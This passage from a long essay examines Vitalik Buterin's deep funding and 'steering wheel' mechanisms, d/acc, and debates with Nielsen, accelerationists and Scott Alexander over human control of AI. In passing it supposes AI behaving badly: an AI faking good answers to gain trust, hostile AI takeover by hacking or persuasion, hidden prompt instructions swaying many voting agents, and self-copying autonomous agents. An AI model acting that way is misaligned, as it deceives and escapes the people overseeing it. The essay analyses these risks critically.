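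A good score also proves only that a model has predicted its target. Gitcoin's *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a contest in which 11 models forecast how an earlier round would divide $1.5 million. The best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for guessing. The winners relied heavily on how many people had given to each project before and how much they had given. Those figures help predict a project's popularity, whether or not the project deserves it.

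### When solvers make the same mistake

Blending works when the ratio is too high in some lists and too low in others. In the worked example, the ratio was 2 in one list and 4 in the other, so a mixture could reach 3. If the ratio were between 4 and 6 in every list, no mixture could go below 4, however many solvers took part.

The same limit applies to averages. If n forecasts each have an error variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of c, the error variance of their average is c + (1 − c) ÷ n. Averaging nine independent forecasts reduces it to 0.11. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging nine reduces it only to 0.56, and no number of forecasts can bring it below 0.5. The number of entrants is therefore a poor measure of how much competition there is.

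Niemerg saw a shared bias of this kind when using a language model to imitate the ten most active jurors. The imitations tended to favour whichever project came first alphabetically and to fall back on round multipliers such as 5, habits that came from the model they shared.

Jurors can correct an error shared by the competing AI answers only if they don't make it themselves, and the newer tool, Verdict, makes that less certain by showing them an AI suggestion for each comparison. Niemerg based these suggestions on weights from Gasquez, who also competes in the contests, and instructed the model to depart from those weights less than 10 per cent of the time. For dependencies, maintainers see a table that AI has already filled in, and they typically correct four to seven entries. The same AI weights set the market's opening prices, and an entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* used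 the app's pre-filled weights as an input.

Niemerg intended the AI suggestions as a reference point for people who had been exaggerating differences. Jurors praised the AI summaries of unfamiliar projects more than any other feature. Still, when a juror accepts a suggestion, the "human" standard used to judge AIs may be another AI's opinion. Hiding the suggestions from a random half of the jurors would show how much the suggestions change jurors' answers.

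### Gaming and challenges

If jurors only said which of two repos mattered more, a team might gain by splitting its code into several repos that each collected a share. This is partly why the organisers kept the question of how many times more one repo mattered than the other. Splitting can also hurt, as it did for the analytics site Grow the Pie, whose three repos were each too weak to qualify.

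Yeung and colleagues propose a challenge procedure. Anyone who adds a project to the graph posts a bond, and loses it if the project fails to rank in the top 128. Anyone who thinks a weight is wrong can bet against it or pay for a jury to examine it, and large price swings can also trigger a review. Yeung and colleagues expect paid reviews to be rare because the threat of one should deter most manipulation.

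The possible loss from manipulating a price has to be large compared with the possible gain. Suppose a GG24 project is worth 3 per cent and its supporters push its price to 5 per cent, which raises its payment from $10,500 to $17,500. If they did this by buying 20,000 tokens for at most 5 cents each, and the jury later settled them at 3 cents, they would lose at most $400. Other traders could profit by selling to them, but with $1,500 of trading in the whole market there may be few such traders. One member of the committee that reviewed the trial's entries raised this problem, and was comfortable with markets tested against a dataset but not with markets as the only way to give away money.

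Another problem, in a contest that pays entrants by their lists' share of the blend, is that someone can copy a good list and take part of its author's reward without improving the result. Organisers can prevent this by keeping lists secret until the deadline. In GG24, entrants could also wait until the contest closed to explain their methods.

### Questions about private data

The scheme is harder to run when the evidence is confidential, as with job applications or security reports, because solvers can't answer questions about documents they aren't allowed to see. They could submit a program instead of a list. The organisers already want solvers to submit bots, mainly to rerun them in later rounds.

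An organisation could run such a bot in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides the data even from the computer's owner. It could also use multi-party computation, in which several computers work on encrypted pieces of the data and none has access to all of it. Either way, the organisation would release only the bot's answers. A trusted execution environment requires trusting the processor's manufacturer, while multi-party computation is slow for large models. Neither method stops a bot from hiding a secret in its answers, so the organisation would also have to restrict the bot's output.

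Some people would still have to serve as jurors and read the evidence. A public market also needs published results to settle, but Gitcoin's retrospective notes that many funders keep their grants private because new applicants would otherwise ask for what others received.

### Buterin's own four tests

The scoring rule does well on Buterin's four tests of credible neutrality, but the system around it does worse. The rule fits on one line and names no specific people, and anyone with the data can check the calculations.

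The first jurors joined by nomination, invitation or application. GG24 opened the role to anyone with an Ethereum name, but a committee of three decides which judgements count, and new members need two of its three votes. Two of the three come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose repos are among those competing for the money. The organisers call the committee a stopgap and have asked for help in designing a better one. They also used the trial's winning model to shortlist repos, removed some by hand, and added their own deep funding repo to the list of recipients. They disclosed all this, but Buterin's first test forbids a rule that lets the organiser's project enter by a separate route.

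Outsiders also had trouble verifying the trial. The contest rules required each juror's answers to be divided between training and testing in fixed proportions, but a team of late entrants noticed that the split varied widely, from eight to two for one juror to about half and half for another. The team did not allege favouritism, but argued that a neutral contest should leave no room to suspect it. Organisers can't publish the answers early, because solvers would copy them, as Achankun did. But they could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden answers beforehand, so that anyone could later confirm the answers hadn't been changed.

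The organisers have also changed the design often. Within about a year they replaced a contest with a market, random pairs with pairs that jurors partly choose, and squared errors with the Huber loss. Most of these changes fixed faults, and an experiment should change as people learn from it. But each change also shifts money between projects that the designers already know by name.

Buterin's later comments on deep funding were mixed. According to Coinlive, he praised it for rewarding merit and for using AI in a way that respects human agency. Live Bitcoin News' *vitalik backs gitcoin deep funding after gg23 challenge win* reports that he also thought it belonged to a "stable era", because it assumes that many people will agree to put their money into a single mechanism.

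### Personal agents that vote

In February 2026 Buterin proposed another way to reduce the demands on human attention, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes AI Agents to Automate Ethereum DAO Voting* (2026). Each member of a DAO would have a personal AI agent that learns their views from their writing and stated values, then votes on their behalf on matters they have no time to study. The agent would handle routine votes and refer important ones to its owner. Prediction markets would reward good proposals and filter out spam. MEXC also reports that zero-knowledge proofs would let members prove they are eligible to vote without revealing who they are. This would make bribery harder, provided members can't prove to a buyer how they voted.

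With voting agents, members don't have to delegate their votes to a large token holder, and no single model governs the DAO. But a voting agent is checked only by its owner, whereas a solver has to match a jury's judgments to get paid. If the owner reviews 20 of the agent's 1,000 votes and agrees with them all, the agent could still be getting as many as 14 per cent wrong, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Agents built on the same model could also be manipulated by the same instruction hidden in a proposal, so thousands of separate votes would act almost like a single vote.

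BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees with Buterin that low turnout and concentrated power are problems but rejects his remedy. BeTrueCore would have people cast their own votes, with cryptography to protect them from social pressure. That would help members who are afraid to vote honestly, but it would not give anyone the time to read hundreds of proposals.

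## d/acc and the dispute over whether humans would keep control

A jury or a market can steer AI only if people have the power to enforce the jury's or market's decisions. d/acc is Buterin's plan for people to keep that power. He set it out in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin agreed that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm. But he thought direction mattered as well as speed, and that companies seeking profit would not find the right direction automatically.

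The "acc" stands for acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) spells out the "d" as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive". Differential acceleration means speeding up some technologies more than others, in this case defensive ones, which help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. The protection should also be decentralized and democratic, so that people don't have to give a central authority more power in exchange for safety.

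Buterin explains why d/acc combines defence, decentralization and acceleration by describing what happens when each is missing. Without the preference for defence, the world is in constant danger of a catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then ruling permanently. Without decentralization, the authority in charge may itself cause the disaster. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. His case for defence is partly political, because he expects wars that end in rule by the strongest where attack is easy. He cites Switzerland as a free society that was hard to invade.

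In one example, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042, when most buildings have air filters and people have cheap devices that detect a virus in the breath. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and the filters halve that to two. If 60 per cent of people stay at home or wear masks when their devices detect the virus, and so never pass it on, the figure falls to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks, even though the other 40 per cent ignore the warning. Without the filters, the same behaviour would leave the figure at 1.6 and the outbreak would grow.

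Buterin applies the same thinking to a hostile AI, which might take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague or persuading people to trust it. He therefore wants better computer security, protection against disease and ways to tell what is true.

### Liability and a pause button

One criticism of the 2023 essay was that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is only about six years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this especially compelling, and in January 2025 he offered two ways to slow that work.

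Buterin's first proposal is legal liability, starting with the people who use AI, because they decide what it does. This would encourage companies to build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", which respond to their user's intentions, rather than agents that act for themselves. Since many users could not pay for a catastrophe, he would extend liability to the companies that build models and offer them as services. He also suggests holding the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks liable, which would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security.

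Buterin prefers liability to detailed rules because rules become outdated quickly. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below that threshold. Neither liability nor detailed rules would restrain armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster.

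If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies all sign an approval every week. The signatures would cover every machine at once, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. The scheme would not cover consumer devices.

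Because the hardware needs all three signatures to keep running, any one body could halt most of the world's AI, or threaten to. The hardware could also stop by accident. If each body independently missed one weekly signature in 100, it would stop about three times every two years. The scheme treats countries equally, but it still creates a powerful central authority, which d/acc is supposed to avoid.

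Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects laptops to match the supercomputers of five years earlier, so a pause is useful only if people spend it building defences.

### What the steering wheel leaves out

Buterin used the phrase about engines and steering wheels in the January 2025 essay, eight weeks before the post that took it as its title. There it described deep funding, a way to pay for open technology that markets neglect. The post and d/acc share the aim of spreading power widely, and in both, AI is a tool that lets people do more of what they already want.

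The post proposes a design for institutions and does not solve alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. A scoring rule can show that an AI's answers match a jury's, but not why. An AI with other aims might give excellent answers for years because doing so would earn it money and trust. The rules also work only if a losing AI accepts its loss. A market trader can't overturn the courts, but a superintelligence might be able to take over the computers that run the mechanism.

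Competition limits this danger while no AI is far ahead. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin described how a small lead could widen. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases. For example, if an AI's rate of improvement is proportional to the square of its ability, and one AI starts at 1.1 while another starts at 1, the first will reach 110 by the time the second reaches 10. The second AI is then no longer much of a check on the first.

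Buterin's own long-run answer is to bring people and AI closer together, which designing juries or markets does not help to do. He would build tools rather than independent agents now, connect them more tightly to people through brain-computer interfaces, and eventually arrive at a superintelligence that is part human and part machine.

### Nielsen's objections

Michael Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, responded to d/acc in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), two days after Buterin introduced it. His objections predate the steering-wheel post by 15 months, so they concern d/acc's philosophy and not the post's mechanisms.

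Nielsen liked the essay but doubted that anyone could reliably sort technologies into offensive and defensive. Many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive, and a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin had acknowledged that the classification would be imperfect. A funder could still often judge whether a technology is mainly offensive or defensive, but funders who disagree about who threatens whom will also disagree about what counts as defence.

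Nielsen also asked how to change markets so that safety is profitable. The makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he recast alignment as the problem of aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, with the development of safer technology. The closest thing Buterin has to a reply is deep funding, which is a way to divide money among useful projects but requires somebody to provide the money first.

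A third objection is that technology gives power to the people who make it, even when the code is open. Nielsen is free to modify his browser, but in practice he is "stuck with what I'm given". AI might help by rewriting software for anyone who asks, but Nielsen expected only a little improvement, because specifying what you want is a difficult skill, as film directors know. The same difficulty applies to the steering wheel, because people have to specify what they want when they write questions for a jury or choose the measure for a market.

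The objection Nielsen considered most serious concerns "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and are easy to make once someone knows how. If they exist, he argued, the only sensible protection is for nobody to learn how to make them. Better defences would not stop such technologies. Buterin's hardware pause might delay the discovery of such a recipe, but by his own account only for a few years.

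Nielsen later extended this to AI safety research. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argued that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence gives to whoever has it, whether or not the AI goes out of control. Much alignment work could therefore bring disaster closer by making powerful systems arrive sooner. An AI that faithfully obeys its users would be a perfect engine in Buterin's sense, but it would still lead to disaster if a user wanted a recipe for ruin.

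### The accelerationist objection

Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, object from the opposite side. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the computing company Extropic, started the movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm a16z, he and Buterin debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

The accelerationist argument is strongest against the pause button. Anyone able to stop dangerous AI research can stop other research too, and may use that power to protect themselves from competitors. Delay harms people who would have benefited from new medicines and cheaper goods, and Buterin accepts that this harm is very large. An accelerationist can add that nobody knows in advance which technologies will be defensive, so it is better to let many people try everything.

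Buterin replies that spreading technology widely may prevent one group from ruling everyone, but doesn't help if attack is easier than defence. He also thinks e/acc has no good answer to the risk that humans as a whole lose power to AIs. Verdon may not see this as a failing, since in his manifesto he declares no particular allegiance to biological life and expects intelligence to need other materials to spread to the stars. Better evidence about whether attack is easier than defence could settle the first disagreement, but not the one about whether it matters if humans are in charge.

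### When institutions stop needing people

People could lose power without any AI attacking them, an argument often called gradual disempowerment. Governments need soldiers, taxpayers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. People can influence these institutions partly because they can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work instead, people may keep their right to vote but lose the threat of refusal that made others respect it.

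Buterin made a version of this argument in the 2023 essay, in passages that Nielsen quotes. A dictator who wants a war has to persuade human soldiers to fight it, and a robot army would remove that check. Buterin also noted that OpenAI could serve over 100 million customers with 500 employees. He feared that the same methods would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

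Nielsen answered that people already have less control than Buterin implied, because they respond to large organisations and economic pressures that no individual directs. In his view, anyone who justifies building superintelligence by asking what would happen if China did it first has already surrendered much control to something larger than any human.

The argument poses a problem for the steering-wheel design, which deliberately reduces the human contribution to a few hundred bits. If 200 of an organisation's 1,000 staff walk out over a bad decision, its managers have to listen. If AIs do the work and 20 human jurors walk out, the managers can find 20 more. Jurors have formal authority, but little bargaining power if somebody decides to ignore them.

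A blockchain can help because a program on it can be written to release money only with the jury's answers. This protects the jury's control over funds the program already holds, but it can't force anyone to add more money or force a government to obey the result.

### Can people check an AI that is smarter than they are?

Buterin's design also needs people to judge work they could not have done themselves. An analogy from his 2023 essay suggests how this could fail. He asked readers to imagine that they were legally the slave of an eight-year-old child and could talk to the child for a long time. He thought they could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. The child, like a juror, has all the legal authority, but the slave understands much more.

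Competition can make the problem worse. Suppose 1 per cent of AI proposals are harmful but look better to the jury than any good proposal. If the jury picks the most attractive proposal, it is more likely to choose a harmful one when there are more entries. Now suppose rival AIs, paid to find faults, expose nine in ten of the harmful proposals before the jury votes.

| Number of proposals | Chance of a harmful choice | Chance if rivals expose nine in ten |
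|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Paying rivals to find faults helps a lot but does not remove the problem, and it helps much less if the rivals all miss the same faults. A larger contest needs better fault-finding to stay as safe as a small one.

Distilled human judgement avoids part of this problem because jurors answer their own questions instead of choosing between AI sales pitches. This protection is weaker when jurors rely on AI summaries or suggestions, as they do in Verdict.

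Some mistakes show up only after the event. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers had every reason to check their work carefully, yet the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. A market or a jury can penalise a bad forecast afterwards, but that is little use if the decision was irreversible.

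Nielsen had offered chess as a more hopeful comparison in 2023. Computers play it far better than people, yet people still run the game and hold the world championship. But chess organisers can keep computers out, and nobody loses a war or a business as a result. Buterin expected civilizations where people play a secondary role to outperform those where people insist on control, and the pressure to give up control is much weaker in chess.

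### Shortening the feedback distance

In February 2026 a developer calling himself Sigil described an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself without human help. Buterin replied that "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI was bad for the world. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he thought such agents currently produced worthless content instead of solving people's problems. He expected that once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, these agents would increase the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humans.

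The steering-wheel design seems to conflict with this principle. If a jury answers 100 questions and AI answers a million, there is one human judgement for every 10,000 decisions. The jury's answers still determine which AIs get paid, whereas Sigil's agent only needs to find customers. But the mechanism doesn't restrict who can compete, so an agent like Sigil's could enter as a solver, win, and use the prize money to make more copies of itself. To prevent this, organisers would need rules about who may compete, which would make the mechanism less neutral.

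### The argument over Plan C

Buterin's most recent argument is with the blogger Scott Alexander, one of his heroes since his teens. It concerns the companies that build AI, not the mechanisms meant to let humans steer it.

Alexander was responding to people who want safety-minded AI companies to stop, and their employees to quit, even if competitors carry on. He calls this position SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). His first choice is a pause that everyone joins, which he calls Plan A, after a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

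Alexander doubts that Plan A will happen. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), many of the futures in which humanity survives are ones where Plan A failed and careful companies made the best of a race. Alexander calls this fallback Plan C. Plan C is less likely to work if the most careful people leave the leading companies.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) describes Plan C as one in which safety-minded companies first widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and concentrate on making one AI safe, which they release at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin considers this the opposite of principles he had learned from Alexander, though he says he has only medium confidence in his view.

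Buterin borrows Alexander's distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A punch is symmetric because it works as well for bad people as for good ones, while honest debate is asymmetric because it tends to favour whoever is right. Racing ahead in AI is symmetric because any company or country can decide that it is the responsible one and must therefore win. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he warned that several companies following Plan C would begin to see one another as threats, and that pressure to keep a lead would reward secrecy.

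Alexander replied that he had repeatedly said he preferred a mutual pause or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the narrower pause might fail. But he would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers another comparison. In it, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy later. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

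These analogies differ in whether the careful party's weapon endangers everyone. Ukraine's army does not threaten humanity, but a superintelligence built by a careful company might. Whether quitting makes sense depends partly on how likely that is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving under Plan A, and that SURA raises the chance of getting Plan A from 10 to 15 per cent but cuts Plan C's chance of success by a tenth.

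| Chance of survival under Plan C | Overall, without SURA | Overall, with SURA |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, falling to 45% | 54% | 52% |
| 10%, falling to 9% | 18% | 21% |

SURA does harm if Plan C is fairly promising and helps if Plan C is nearly hopeless. Mowshowitz doubts the trade-off is this simple, and thinks reasonable versions of SURA might also improve Plan C's chances. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a way to reduce the downside. A company could stop its research on making AI more capable, move the staff to safety and products, and resume the research if nobody else stopped. Irving concedes that companies would find it hard to act on such a promise, because the evidence about their rivals' actions would be ambiguous.

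In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), which the AI company Mechanize sponsored, Nicholas Decker argues that a lead is valuable because monitoring and delay cost money, and companies can afford them only if they are ahead. That is plausible, but a company must also choose to use its lead for caution, and Buterin worries that it will use the lead to stay ahead instead.

Buterin instead proposes spreading defensive tools so widely that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights between countries so that no organisation controlled all of them. He sympathises with companies in China and elsewhere that publish their weights, because this makes other countries less dependent on a few firms.

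The last two ideas can't both apply to the same model. Splitting the weights gives several countries a say in how people use it, while publishing them permanently gives up that control. Publishing also gives attackers the same model as defenders, so it fits d/acc only where defenders gain more from it. A possible compromise is to publish weaker models and split the most dangerous ones, but somebody would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

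### Giving up control on purpose

Some people think humanity should eventually hand control to AI. Connor Williams, who opposes the idea, calls it "handoverism" in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026). He cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has rejected the label, but Williams thinks it fairly describes what Amodei has written. The dispute is about human control in general, not Buterin's proposal.

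Someone can accept a handover without valuing machines above people. They may expect every attempt to keep control to fail, perhaps after a destructive struggle, or to leave a few humans with power over everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, does not want a handover, but argues that the suggested alternatives he knows of, except not building superintelligence, are either worse or too unstable to last.

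Buterin had raised the same problem in 2023 with one of those alternatives. He doubted that many competing AIs would stay balanced, because markets often end in monopoly. He prefers a merger of people and machines, but it would have to happen before independent AI pulled ahead.
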